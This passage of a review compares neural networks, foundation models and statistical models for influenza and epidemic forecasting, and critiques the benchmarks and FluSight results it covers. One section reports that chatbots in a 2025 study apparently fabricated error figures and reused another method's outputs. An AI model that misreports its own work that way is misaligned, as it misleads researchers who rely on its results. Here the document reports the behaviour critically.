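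They also calculated logarithmic scores but left out ARIMA, saying that it does not produce probabilistic forecasts. It does, because its noise term implies a normal distribution around each forecast. The probabilistic comparison therefore lacked EpiDeep's closest rival on point forecasts. The reported scores are also hard to believe, with EpiDeep's average penalty for short-term forecasts between 27 and 41, depending on the season. If these are averages per forecast, the network typically gave the correct bin a probability of less than one in a hundred billion. The figures may instead be sums over many weeks.

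Empirical Bayes, the older method, predicted the peak week with lower error than EpiDeep in six of the seven seasons, so it would have been the better choice for a health agency that wanted to know when hospitals would be busiest.

### Convolutional networks and a last-value baseline

Lee, Ray and Safta (2021), in *The predictive skill of convolutional neural networks models for disease forecasting*, used convolutional networks to forecast influenza-like illness (ILI) in 49 US states and included a simple baseline that repeats last week's value. Each network layer combines weeks spaced twice as far apart as those in the layer before, so a few layers can cover more than two years of history. One version, called SNAIL, also has an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the most informative weeks.

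The networks were trained on seven seasons and tested on 2018/19, with 2017/18 used to decide when to stop training. These are the errors for forecasts one week ahead, averaged over the states.

| Model | RMSE | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's value | 0.622 | 12.4% |
| Autoregression on 16 weeks | 0.603 | 12.9% |
| ARIMA(3,0,3) | 0.587 | 11.9% |
| Recurrent encoder–decoder | 0.576 | 11.1% |
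| Convolutional network | 0.554 | 11.0% |
| SNAIL | **0.554** | **10.9%** |

SNAIL's RMSE was 11% lower than that of a forecast repeating last week's value and 6% lower than ARIMA's. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an LSTM had about half the RMSE of the same type of ARIMA. That earlier ARIMA may have fitted its data badly, because in the Sandia data an ARIMA with twice the error of a good network would have been far worse than repeating last week's value.

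Even the 6% probably overstates the network's advantage. Lee and colleagues tried at least 36 versions of SNAIL and reported the best one for each measure, apparently choosing it by its results on the test season. They took the ARIMA settings from earlier papers. When they used a single version of SNAIL for every measure, its RMSE was 0.562, or 4% lower than ARIMA's. They didn't test any statistical model on forecasts two to four weeks ahead, which would be more useful to a hospital and where the networks' errors were up to twice as large. They scored only point forecasts, and only for one season.

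Lee and colleagues call the gain over simpler recurrent networks modest. They suggest that flu curves, which usually have one peak and some noise, may not need very complex networks.

### Dante and Inferno

None of the ARIMA models in these studies had built-in information about the typical shape of a flu season. Dante, the model that won FluSight in 2018/19, estimates that shape from all states and past seasons together. Osthus and Moran (2021), in *Multiscale influenza forecasting*, describe it as a purely statistical model that has no transmission equations and uses only ILI data.

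Dante assumes that each state has a true ILI share θ in each week, and builds it from four terms:

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = μ_all + μ_state + μ_season + μ_interaction

All four vary from week to week. The first is the typical curve for all states and seasons, the second is how a particular state usually differs from it, and the third is how the current season differs across the country. The fourth, an interaction term, covers what is specific to one state in one season. The logarithm keeps θ between 0 and 1.

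Suppose the typical share in the second week of January is 2%, so the first term is log(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. If the state's share is usually high (+0.3) and the season is bad (+0.4), the sum is −3.19, which corresponds to a share of 3.9%.

The reported share has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(1 + λ). Dante estimates a separate λ for each state, and the estimates are larger in states where more patients visit the reporting clinics, although the model is not given patient counts.

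In midseason, Dante has estimates of the first two terms for all the remaining weeks. It estimates the season term from every state at once, so a small state with noisy data benefits from evidence in other states that the winter is severe. This term is a random walk that runs backwards from the last week of the season. To forecast, Dante fills the gap between the latest data and an endpoint that past seasons help to estimate. By itself, the interaction term could fit past data well but would be useless for forecasting, so the model pulls it towards zero.

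A computer draws thousands of sets of values consistent with the data and generates a possible future from each. The regional and national forecasts are population-weighted averages of the state forecasts, so the three levels always agree.

Osthus and Moran compared Dante with DBM, a strong earlier model that includes an SIR component and treats each place separately. They measured skill, which is roughly the average probability a model gave to values near the outcome. Dante scored 0.372 to DBM's 0.337 for states, and 0.439 to 0.426 for the whole country. Both models trained on seasons after the one being forecast as well as before it, and both used revised ILI data, so the scores are useful only for comparing the two models. Dante's 90% intervals were about right for states but contained too few outcomes at the national level. Osthus and Moran also warn that Dante would be little use for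 a new disease, which has no past seasons to learn from.

Dante needs almost two hours to produce forecasts for 64 places. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, shortened this to two minutes or less by fitting each place separately on its own processor. Inferno has only two terms:

log(θₜ/(1 − θₜ)) = γₜ + δₜ

Here γₜ is the value of the place's average curve in week t, and δₜ is this season's departure from it. The correlation between the departures in two different weeks t and t′ is φ exp(−λ(t − t′)²), where Inferno estimates φ and λ (not the λ in Dante) from past seasons. If ILI has been above the usual curve for the last few weeks, Inferno forecasts that it will stay above for a while, and that the departure will then drift back towards its average for the season. Inferno estimates only 40 numbers per place from past seasons, 35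 of which are the weekly values of γ.

Osthus reran the 2018/19 challenge with the data available on each forecast date, and Inferno would have come second, behind Dante. Under a stricter version of the score, which gives no credit for values near the outcome, it would have come fourth in the national and regional contest and third in the state contest.

### Web searches against Dante

Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*, compared neural networks directly with Dante. The networks' inputs were national ILI and the daily frequency of flu-related Google searches. The study assumes that ILI figures arrive two weeks late and search data after about a day, so searches can reveal a rise before the official figures do.

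Their main network is recurrent. For each day, it forecasts ILI and searches, then uses those forecasts as inputs for the next day. For the two weeks in which real search data are available but ILI data are not, it uses the real search data instead of its forecasts. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and repeated runs with slightly different weights in the last layer account for uncertainty about the network itself.

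Morris and colleagues count the forecast horizon from the last published ILI figure, so a "7 days ahead" forecast concerns a day that is already a week in the past, and the networks can use searches made after that day. At that horizon, the best network's mean absolute error was 0.17 percentage points with all available searches, lower than Dante's 0.25, but it rose to 0.32 when Morris and colleagues withheld the newest two weeks of searches.

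The main comparison excluded those searches at every horizon. Without them, the best networks had 5% lower error and 12% higher skill than Dante across four seasons and four horizons. The table gives the absolute error for each season, averaged over horizons of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days.

| Season | Dante | Best networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 0.41 | **0.35** |
| 2016/17 | **0.32** | 0.41 |
| 2017/18 | 0.74 | **0.56** |
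| 2018/19 | **0.35** | 0.40 |

The networks and Dante each did better in two seasons. Without 2017/18, Dante's average error would have been 7% lower than the networks'. The networks' advantage came in that exceptionally severe season, when good forecasts mattered most, but one season is weak evidence that it would happen again. Morris and colleagues suggest that search data help most when a season is unusual. In their data, 2015/16 was least like earlier seasons, and the networks did well in it.

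Dante had ILI data from 63 states and regions, while the networks had only the national series and search data, which Dante lacked. Dante was also refitted before each forecast, unlike the networks. Both trained on seasons after the test season, because Dante did much worse in this comparison without them. Dante won the real 2018/19 challenge without data from future seasons.

When Morris and colleagues restored the newest search data, the networks' error was 14% lower than Dante's and their skill 34% higher. This result is closer to what such a network could do in practice, but the networks had two weeks of information that Dante lacked. A statistical model can use such data too. Osthus and Moran report that internet data improved DBM, and they were working on adding it to Dante.

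Dante's intervals had better coverage than the main network's. Morris and colleagues attribute this to their width, since they were sometimes more than twice as wide as the network's. They also credit the networks with earlier warnings of the peak. But forecasting a peak three weeks too early is as large an error as forecasting it three weeks too late. At the 21-day horizon, the average timing error was 28 days for both Dante and the networks.

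Two details of the data could also have helped the networks. Morris and colleagues used a saved copy of the ILI series rather than the figures first published each week. They also estimated daily values by fitting a smooth cubic curve through the weekly points, which gave slightly better accuracy on the test seasons than straight lines did. Such a curve depends on the points on both sides, so if they fitted it to the whole series before splitting off the test data, the last few daily values before each forecast would contain some information about the following week.

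### How much the baseline matters

The four earlier studies each included a weak statistical model and a stronger one. The table shows how much lower the best single network's RMSE was than each statistical model's.

| Study | Weakest competitor | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one week ahead | ARIMA without search or weather data: 19% | Lasso: 6% |
| Li and colleagues | Autoregression on three weeks: 15% | ARGO: 7% |
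| Adhikari and colleagues | Average of all past seasons: 42% | ARIMA: 14% |
| Lee and colleagues | Last week's value: 11% | ARIMA: 6% |

The networks' advantage over the strongest competitor was at most half as large in three of the four studies and not much more than half in the other. None of these competitors was as strong as Dante. A gain of 6% can still matter because the best forecasters have similar scores. Osthus calculated that a 6% drop in skill would lower a model in FluSight's top ten by almost three places on average. But a gain of that size could also come from using the test season to choose settings.

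Using revised data could also change the margin between a neural network and a statistical model. Revisions probably help an autoregression on ILI more than a network that also uses search data, because the network already has that week's searches. Studies that use only revised ILI data may therefore underestimate the benefit of search data.

Some recent studies of neural networks include no statistical model for comparison. *ChatGPT-Assisted Deep Learning Models for Influenza-Like Illness Prediction in Mainland China* (2025) compares five networks that forecast the share of patients with influenza-like illness who test positive for influenza. The researchers wrote the code with ChatGPT's help, trained the networks on data from 2014 to 2023, and tested them on the first 39 weeks of 2024. TiDE, a relatively simple network without recurrence or attention, performed best, with a mean absolute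 error of 5.6 percentage points nationally.

TiDE's mean percentage error was 72% nationally and more than 400% in northern China. A forecast of zero every week would have an error of 100%, so by this measure TiDE did worse in the north than a forecast of no influenza. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero, as it is in summer, so the forecasts weren't necessarily useless. Comparing them with a seasonal average or the previous week's value would have shown whether they were any good.

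Another 2025 study, *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, has a much better comparison. It builds the SIR equations into a neural network and compares the network with entries to Influcast, Italy's forecasting challenge, using WIS and coverage. The network did not take part in the challenge, and its forecasts were made after the outcomes were known. Overall, it performed about as well as the other models and usually ranked above the bottom three. It had a better WIS than one of the two statistical entries, but the other was among the stronger models by WIS. That stronger entry was still badly overconfident, as its 90% intervals contained only 31% of outcomes.

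### The case for networks with more data

Advocates of neural networks can reply that a comparison on ILI data alone excludes an advantage of networks, which can pool many regions and take in search, weather or mobility data that a simple autoregression leaves out. A more accurate forecast is useful to a health agency even if the improvement comes from the extra information. Morris and colleagues' results support this argument, since their main network was consistently more accurate with search data than without it.

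However, statistical models can do most of this too. Dante pools data across states and seasons, ARGO uses 100 search terms, and the linear models in Hong Kong had all 79 of the network's inputs. An agency choosing between a network and a statistical model therefore needs to compare them on the same data. Morris and colleagues tested networks with and without search data, but tested Dante only without it. Testing Dante with search data would show how much of the networks' advantage comes from that data.

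There is some evidence that the network itself improves forecasts. Morris and colleagues found that an elastic net, a type of linear regression, was less accurate than their networks when given the same ILI and search data. In Hong Kong, the network also did somewhat better than linear models with the same inputs. But none of these linear models had Dante's model of a typical season. An agency that relies on search data also depends on a private company to keep supplying them.

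## Benchmarks across many diseases

The influenza studies each tested a few models on one disease. A benchmark runs a fixed set of models on many datasets under the same rules, so a chance match between one model and one epidemic affects the results less. Recent benchmarks also cover foundation models, which are large networks trained on many time series, often from several fields. These models can forecast from recent counts with little or no further training. If the patterns they learned from other data carry over to disease, their earlier training could partly make up for the small number of recorded epidemics.

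### Foundation models on 40 datasets

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 40 datasets. Twenty-one of the datasets cover COVID-19, nine cover dengue, and the rest cover chickenpox, chikungunya, influenza, measles, tuberculosis and Zika. Each dataset contains 4 to 107 related series, such as one for each province of a country, with 60 to 2,088 observations per series. Short-range forecasts cover 7 days for daily data, 4 weeks for weekly data and 6 months for monthly data. Medium-range forecasts cover twice as long, and long-range forecasts cover 30 days, 12 weeks and 24 months, respectively.

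Their main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the average error divided by the average change from one observation to the next in the training data. If counts change by an average of 50 a week and the forecasts miss by an average of 25, the MASE is 0.5. The table gives average ranks for 13 of the models, where 1 is best and 15 is worst.

| Model | Short range, MASE | Medium range, MASE | Short range, RMSE |
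|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | **2.04** | **2.45** | **2.80** |
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 2.43 | 2.51 | 3.44 |
| KAN | 5.66 | 6.21 | 5.22 |
| Random forest | 6.04 | 6.28 | 8.07 |
| XGBoost | 6.28 | 5.47 | 8.44 |
| DLinear | 8.79 | 8.31 | 7.37 |
| DeepAR | 9.26 | 9.24 | 10.34 |
| TiDE | 9.32 | 9.42 | 7.17 |
| LSTM | 9.35 | 9.09 | 10.24 |
| N-HiTS | 9.37 | 9.23 | 7.02 |
| Transformer | 10.22 | 10.31 | 10.73 |
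| "Naive" | 10.29 | 10.56 | 11.98 |
| N-BEATS | 11.83 | 11.66 | 8.76 |

The two foundation models led at every range, with TimesFM first at long range (average rank 2.21). The next three were KAN, a neural network that learns the shape of its own nonlinear functions; random forest, which averages many decision trees; and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. These three ranked above the LSTM, DeepAR (a forecaster built from LSTM cells) and the Transformer. But by RMSE, two other deep networks, N-HiTS and TiDE, ranked above both tree methods, so the results don't show that simple learners beat deep networks in general.

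Panja and colleagues tested whether the differences in rank could be chance. A Friedman test, which asks whether all the models could be equally good, gave p-values far below 0.01 for every range and measure. A second test compares each model with the best one. In its usual form, with k models and n datasets, two average ranks differ significantly at the 5% level if they are further apart than

q × √(k(k + 1)/(12n))

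where q is about 4.8 for 15 models. With 40 datasets the threshold is 3.4 ranks. Chronos-2 and TimesFM are well within it of each other, and KAN is just outside it at short range, 3.6 ranks behind Chronos-2. XGBoost is only 3.0 behind at medium range, which this formula does not count as significant. By RMSE, the gap between KAN and the foundation models was not significant either.

Both tests treat the datasets as independent, and more than half of them record the same pandemic. The real uncertainty is therefore larger.

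The foundation models did less well on some short series with many zeros. On the COVID-19 data from Chile, which cover 97 days and are 71% zeros, DeepAR had the lowest short-range MASE, while Chronos-2 ranked fourth and TimesFM sixth. Chronos-2 ranked first on Australian data that are 61% zeros but cover 1,271 days, so zeros alone don't explain the weaker results. XGBoost also beat both foundation models on dengue in Brazil, with a short-range MASE of 0.95, against 1.61 for Chronos-2 and 1.75 for TimesFM. Panja and colleagues suggest that sudden, irregular outbreaks favor models that adapt to local patterns.

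### Quiet test periods and untuned networks

The ranks are weak evidence of how the models handle a growing epidemic. Panja and colleagues describe their test as both "fixed-origin" and "rolling-window", but their error formulas cover only one stretch after the training data. If that stretch is the end of each series, both US influenza tests fall between July and September 2020, outside the flu season. The short-range test on the state data would then cover four weeks of late summer. TimesFM's average error in that test was 35, less than half the 75 of TiDE, the best model without pretraining.

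Many of the COVID-19 series also end in periods with few cases. The Czech data, for example, run to the end of May 2024, and Chronos-2 missed by 0.70 cases per region per day, N-HiTS by 0.73 and XGBoost by 0.86. These differences are too small to matter to a hospital, but they count as much towards the average rank as differences of thousands of cases elsewhere.

The "naive" model in the same Czech test is supposed to repeat the last observation, but it missed by 217 cases per region per day, and by almost as much when the forecast started a week earlier. Repeating the last value could hardly produce such large errors in such a quiet period, whereas repeating the average of the whole series would. The model's poor rank is therefore no evidence that the other models beat a last-value baseline.

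It is also the only classical statistical model in the comparison. Panja and colleagues left out vector autoregression, which predicts several series from one another's past values, because long runs of zeros make its estimates unstable. That reason doesn't apply to ARIMA or exponential smoothing, which they also left out but could have fitted to each series separately. They included no mechanistic model and scored only point forecasts.

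Default settings put the ordinary networks at a further disadvantage. Panja and colleagues trained each network for 50 passes through the data without tuning any settings. For tuberculosis in China, the LSTM and DeepAR had symmetric percentage errors of 199.9%, compared with 16% for the random forest. The maximum is 200%, which a model gets by forecasting zero when cases occur. The networks probably received unscaled counts and never learned to produce numbers as large as the roughly 2,000 cases a month that provinces were reporting. A foundation model is already trained, so default settings reduce its accuracy much less.

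### Outcomes the models may have seen

A retrospective test can also overstate a pretrained model's accuracy if the training data included the test series, because the model may have memorized some of the values it is supposed to forecast. Related series in the training data, such as COVID-19 deaths in the same weeks or cases in a neighboring country, can also give the model an unfair advantage.

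All 40 datasets are public, and the latest ends in May 2024, before Chronos-2 was released in 2025. Panja and colleagues describe the pretraining data only in general terms. They say that TimesFM learned from real and synthetic series and that Chronos-2 used large synthetic datasets, but they don't say whether Chronos-2 also used real ones. They report no check for overlap between the pretraining data and the 40 datasets. Leakage could therefore explain some of the foundation models' lead, although the results don't show that it does. Tests on counts published after a model's release would avoid the problem.

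*Application and Comparative Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Epidemic Prediction* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Kimi with six conventional methods on weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Russia. The conventional methods include simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values (here with 80% of the weight on the latest week), Holt's method, which adds a trend, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network. The table gives the mean percentage errors for new cases, averaged over the four countries, for six of the nine methods.

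| Method | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead | Three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | **13.3** | 28.8 | 45.7 |
| Kimi | 18.0 | **18.9** | **19.9** |
| ChatGPT | 20.0 | 37.3 | 54.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 22.6 | 39.9 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek | 24.4 | 37.0 | 48.9 |
| Holt's method | 27.3 | 38.5 | 51.7 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were generally more accurate than the conventional methods, though they call for further validation. But the uploaded data must have included the weeks the chatbots were supposed to predict, because the researchers asked for forecasts of the full sample and their errors, which cannot be calculated without the true values. The series also ended in May 2023, before any of the three models was released, so their training data may have included the same published counts.

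Some of the chatbots' figures probably do not describe real forecasts. ChatGPT's errors for US cases match those of exponential smoothing to every printed digit, on all three measures and at all three horizons, so it evidently ran the same method with the same weight. DeepSeek's mean absolute error for US cases one week ahead is 98,765, and Kimi's figures include 12,345.67 for Russian cases and 1,234.56 for US deaths. These runs of digits suggest that the chatbots made up at least some of the errors instead of calculating them. Kimi's error also barely grows from one week to three, while the errors of the other methods in the table roughly double or more.

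DeepSeek's average contains a simpler mistake. Its percentage error for Russia is listed as 0.223, while those for the other countries are above 30, so the Russian figure is almost certainly a fraction rather than a percentage. Correcting it to 22.3% raises DeepSeek's average error for one-week-ahead forecasts from 24.4% to 29.9%, which is worse than Holt's method. The study therefore provides no evidence that chatbots can forecast epidemics.

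### Training on thousands of outbreaks

A team without a foundation model can still pool data across diseases by training its own network on many past outbreaks. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases from 248 places in *IDOBE*. The oldest records are of smallpox, from 1910, and polio has the most outbreaks, 2,442. They smoothed each time series, cut it at the valleys between waves, kept segments of 8 to 52 weeks, and added four weeks at each end.

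One benchmark compared nine neural networks with ARIMA and ETS, a family of exponential smoothing models. All 11 models forecast 23 quantiles for each of the next four weeks. The networks trained on 60% of the outbreaks, with another 20% used for tuning and the last 20% for testing. ARIMA and ETS learned only from the current outbreak, starting with its first eight weeks.

The table shows WIS divided by the actual number of cases, and a normalized squared error for the median forecast. The temporal fusion transformer combines recurrent layers with attention.

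| Model | Scaled WIS, week 1 | Scaled WIS, week 4 | Squared error, week 1 | Squared error, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| ETS | 4.1 | 7.4 | **1.1** | 1.6 |
| MLP | 3.4 | **3.5** | 1.6 | **1.3** |
| N-BEATS | **2.7** | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| N-HiTS | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Temporal fusion transformer | **2.7** | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| LSTM | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

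The best networks were clearly ahead on scaled WIS, especially at four weeks. ETS had the lowest squared error one week ahead and was tied with the LSTM and N-HiTS at four weeks, so much of the networks' advantage came from their prediction intervals. Eight weeks of data is very little for estimating an interval, and ARIMA and ETS also assumed normally distributed errors.

The scaled WIS values are hard to interpret, though. A forecast of exactly zero with no spread would score 1, yet every model averaged more than 3. The temporal fusion transformer's medians were off by 61% on average, so they would have scored about 0.6 alone, but its full forecasts scored 3.3. Extremely wide intervals or an error in the formula could explain this. The printed formula multiplies a miss outside the 98% interval by 100, while the standard WIS counts the same miss once. If the code uses the printed formula,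 the score penalizes overconfidence far more than it should.

ETS scored best before the peak, and the temporal fusion transformer scored best after it. The transformer's advantage after the peak makes sense because the networks had trained on thousands of complete waves and could learn how waves end. Adiga and colleagues built that pattern into the data by cutting it into single waves, which a forecaster can't do while an epidemic is under way.

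The random split may also have helped the networks because it ignores dates. A network could train on a COVID-19 wave in one state and then forecast the same wave in another. Successive outbreaks in one place also share eight weeks of data because of the added margins. If the earlier outbreak is in the test set, the later one has about a 60% chance of being in the training set, in which case the network has trained on some of the outcomes it has to forecast. Splitting by date would remove both problems. Holding out a whole disease would be a better test for a new pathogen, the situation Adiga and colleagues had in mind.

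They included no last-value baseline, mechanistic model or foundation model.

### Repeating the last value

*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) compared 11 networks that use data from neighboring regions with a baseline that repeats the last observed value. It also tested ARIMA and DLinear, a simple linear model that handles the trend separately from the rest of the series. Across 11 datasets, mostly of COVID-19 in the United States, every method was less accurate than this baseline more than half the time. On US influenza-like illness, all of them did worse than the baseline one week ahead, though some did slightly better at four weeks.

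Almost no method beat the last-value forecast during outbreaks either, although it should be easiest to beat when cases are rising quickly, because it is then always too low. All the methods forecast too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. Noise in the data is one reason for these errors, and leaving out zeros and outliers reduced many methods' errors by 10–25%.

Lyu and colleagues also tried adding epidemiological knowledge to the networks, for example by having them fit SIR equations as a side task during training. Some additions helped particular models, but additions worsened performance more often than they improved it. Even with the best combination for each model and dataset, chosen in hindsight, most methods still performed worse than a forecast that repeated the last observed value.

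They then had an AI agent search for a better model for 24 hours. The agent tried more than 250 ways of using the map of neighboring regions, and its final model beat the last-value forecast on six of the 11 datasets. Removing the map features often improved the forecasts and never made them much worse. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that information from neighboring regions made their network for US influenza more accurate. Li and colleagues used large groups of states as regions and tested only one period, so the two results may not be comparable.

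The test put the networks at a disadvantage because Lyu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch every eight time steps, using only the latest 100 observations, which is less than two years of weekly influenza data. The results are good evidence that these networks fail with such a short history, but they don't show how the same networks would do with ten seasons of data or with pretraining.

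### Where the benchmarks agree

None of these comparisons found one model that was best in every case. The rankings changed with the disease, the forecast horizon and the error measure, which is a reason to combine models or choose among them. *EpiGuard* (2026) uses a language model to pick from a pool of forecasting models for each task.

The LSTM, which many earlier epidemic studies used, did poorly in both benchmarks that included it. Panja and colleagues ranked it below random forests and XGBoost, and Adiga and colleagues found it less accurate than a plain MLP by scaled WIS. Neural networks also did poorly when epidemics were rising. They were less accurate than ETS before the peak in one benchmark, and less accurate than repeating the last observed value during outbreaks in another.

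The benchmark results differ most for N-BEATS, a stack of feedforward blocks in which each block forecasts what the earlier ones missed. It had the worst average rank of 15 models by MASE in the 40-dataset comparison, but was among the best of 11 when Adiga and colleagues tuned it and trained it on thousands of outbreaks. The tests also differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that training data and tuning can matter more than network design.

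None of these studies compared a foundation model with ARIMA, ETS or a mechanistic model, so they don't show whether foundation models beat well-fitted conventional ones. None included a GAN either. The outbreak collection would be suitable for testing one, because it scores probabilistic forecasts and has far more examples than the record of any single disease.

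## Results from real-time forecasting challenges

FluSight teams submit forecasts before the outcome is known, so future data can't leak into a model and inflate its score, as can happen in a retrospective test. In 2023–24, new hospital data came out at about noon each Wednesday, and forecasts were due the same day. In those few hours, a team had to refit its model and produce 23 quantiles for each of four weeks in 53 places, or 4,876 numbers.

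After the 2024–25 season, Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one of its flu models the final, corrected counts instead of the figures available on each forecast date. This change alone improved the model's scores by about 20%. In most retrospective flu studies, neural networks beat the strongest statistical model by only 6–14%, although those studies measured error differently.

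FluSight judges all teams against the same baseline with the same score, and anyone can download their forecasts. This prevents researchers from switching to an easier comparison unnoticed after a poor result.

### The influenza-like illness seasons

Before the pandemic, teams forecast influenza-like illness (ILI) for the whole country and ten regions, and later for states too. Each week they submitted distributions for seven targets: ILI in each of the next four weeks, the week the season would start, the week it would peak and the height of the peak.

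In 2017/18, four teams calling themselves the FluSight Network entered the weighted average of 21 models that Reich and colleagues had committed to in advance. It came second in the challenge. Its score of 0.337 was better than the 0.321 of CDC's ensemble, a plain average of the 28 models submitted that year. CDC adopted the weighted approach for the following season.

Most of the 21 models contributed almost nothing to that average. Only eight had a weight above 0.001 for the weekly targets, and one statistical model from Carnegie Mellon had 0.42. For the seasonal targets, the largest weight (0.26) went to DBM, the Los Alamos model with an SIR component. It would still have been hard to pick one model to rely on, because ten of the 21 beat the model with the best long-run average in at least one season.

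Even the combination had difficulty predicting peaks. Four to six weeks before the 2017/18 peak, it assigned a probability of only about 5% to values near the eventual height. That season's peak was among the three highest since 1997, and in some regions it exceeded the previous record by more than 20%.

Dante won both the regional and the state contest in 2018/19. This fits the finding by Hines and colleagues that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the ILI seasons.

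### Hospital admissions from 2021 to 2024

A model like Dante needs a long record of past data, which was no longer available after the switch to hospital admissions. The table combines results from Mathis and colleagues for the first two seasons with CDC's evaluation of the third. The counts exclude the ensemble, which also beat the baseline every time.

| Season | Entries scored | Entries that beat the baseline | Ensemble's place | Best entry |
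|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 21 | 5 | 2nd | CMU-TimeSeries, an autoregression |
| 2022–23 | 16 | 11 | 5th | MOBS-GLEAM, a mechanistic model |
| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 | 2nd | Flusion, mostly boosted decision trees |

In the 2021–22 influenza season, three quarters of the teams did worse than a forecast that repeated last week's count with a sensible interval around it. The third-best entry only extended the recent trend. The season was unusual, with a late second wave that lasted into June.

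No type of model performed best in every season. PSI-DICE, a mechanistic model from Predictive Science, came second among the entries in 2021–22 and third in 2022–23. MOBS-GLEAM was slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22, with a relative WIS of 1.02, but came first in 2022–23 with 0.61. Hines and colleagues also found no consistent difference between model types in the admissions seasons through 2024–25.

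The ensemble was more dependable than any single model. In 2022–23, its relative WIS by state ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, so it never did worse than the baseline. The individual models' scores ranged from 0.32 to 12.35.

But the ensemble failed when admissions rose fastest. For the target date of November 21, 2022, about two weeks before admissions peaked nationally at 26,600 a week, its one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes. Its four-week-ahead intervals contained 15% in their worst week. Only one model, which was based on human judgment, kept the coverage of its 95% intervals above 80% from October to January, but it had too few forecasts to be included in the full-season ranking.

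The 2023–24 season was milder, but the ensemble's 50% interval still missed the rise in November and the fall in January.

### How neural networks did

Georgia Tech had earlier entered a deep-learning model, GT-DeepCOVID, in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It then entered a neural network, GT-FluFNP, in FluSight's first two seasons of forecasting hospital admissions. GT-FluFNP is a neural process, which learns how similar the current season is to earlier ones and outputs a distribution. Mathis and colleagues reported the following relative WIS values for it and three simpler entries.

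| Entry | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries (autoregression) | **0.74** | **0.67** |
| UMass-trends (extends the recent trend) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GT-FluFNP (neural network) | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The network performed much worse than the autoregression in both seasons. In the second season, it performed clearly better than the baseline and matched the trend extrapolation and the random forest.

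GT-FluFNP's forecasts were overconfident in 2021–22. Its median forecasts missed by 23.4 admissions on average, slightly less than the flat-line baseline's 24.1, but its 95% intervals contained only 69% of outcomes. As a result, the network had a worse weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline. WIS would also penalize a forecaster that omits possible outcomes because of mode collapse, but these results don't show that GT-FluFNP had that problem.

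Virginia Tech's VTSanghani-ExogModel, the only entry in 2022–23 labelled purely as machine learning, narrowly beat the baseline with a score of 0.98. Its 95% intervals contained 61% of outcomes.

The model labels are unreliable. Mathis and colleagues list GT-FluFNP, a neural network, as a statistical model, and they list the random forest only as an ensemble. Averaging the scores by label would therefore count a neural network's results among those of the statistical models.

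MIGHTE-Nsemble, an ensemble that includes machine learning, was more successful, coming fourth in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* describes its method. The team used the long ILI record to estimate hospital admissions for ten earlier seasons, then trained on both these estimates and the real counts. The GAN augmentation studies also tried to create extra training data, but here the added seasons come from real epidemics recorded by another surveillance system.

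### Flusion

The winner in 2023–24 used the same older records more directly. It was an ensemble of two sets of boosted decision trees and an autoregression (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Flusion*). Its relative WIS across the season was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for both the FluSight ensemble and the next-best entry.

At the start of that season, the hospital admissions data contained only one ordinary flu season. Flusion's trees therefore also trained on two longer records:

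- Admission rates from FluSurv-NET, the older network of selected hospitals.
- ILI+, which is the ILI share multiplied by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for influenza. If 5% of visits are for ILI and 20% of tests are positive, ILI+ is 1%.

The three records are in different units, so Ray and colleagues converted them to a common scale. They turned admissions into rates per 100,000 people and took the fourth root of every value, which shrinks the difference between quiet and busy weeks. A rise from 1 to 16 admissions per 100,000 becomes a rise from 1 to 2. They then rescaled and centred each series.

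A decision tree sorts examples into groups by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether Christmas has passed and whether the count rose last week, and predicts one number for each group. Flusion uses boosted trees, as XGBoost does, to predict how much the rescaled count will change from its latest value. Their 114 inputs include the week of the season, the state's population, the number of weeks to or from Christmas, and the recent level, slope and curvature of the series.

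To get a distribution, Ray and colleagues fitted separate trees for each of the 23 quantiles. For a quantile level α, a forecast q and an outcome z, the trees minimize the loss

QS = α × max(z − q, 0) + (1 − α) × max(q − z, 0)

At α = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the forecast is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast one time in ten, as it should for a 0.9 quantile. WIS is twice the average of this loss over all the quantiles, so the trees train on nearly the same measure that FluSight uses to score them, though on rescaled counts. For stability, Ray and colleagues repeated each fit 100 times on random selections of 70% of the seasons and took the median. They used the software's default settings throughout.

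The trees learned from all places and all three records together, so a rise in California's ILI+ could serve as a training example for a rise in Ohio's admissions ten years later. But a forecast for Ohio used only Ohio's own recent admissions as input.

The autoregression was much simpler, with only the last eight weeks of admissions and an indicator for the weeks around Christmas as inputs. All states shared the same coefficients, but each had its own level of noise. Flusion averaged the quantiles of its component models. From the eighth week, it also included a second set of trees that did not use the current level of the series as an input.

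After the season, Ray and colleagues reran the components and several altered versions, using the data available on each date.

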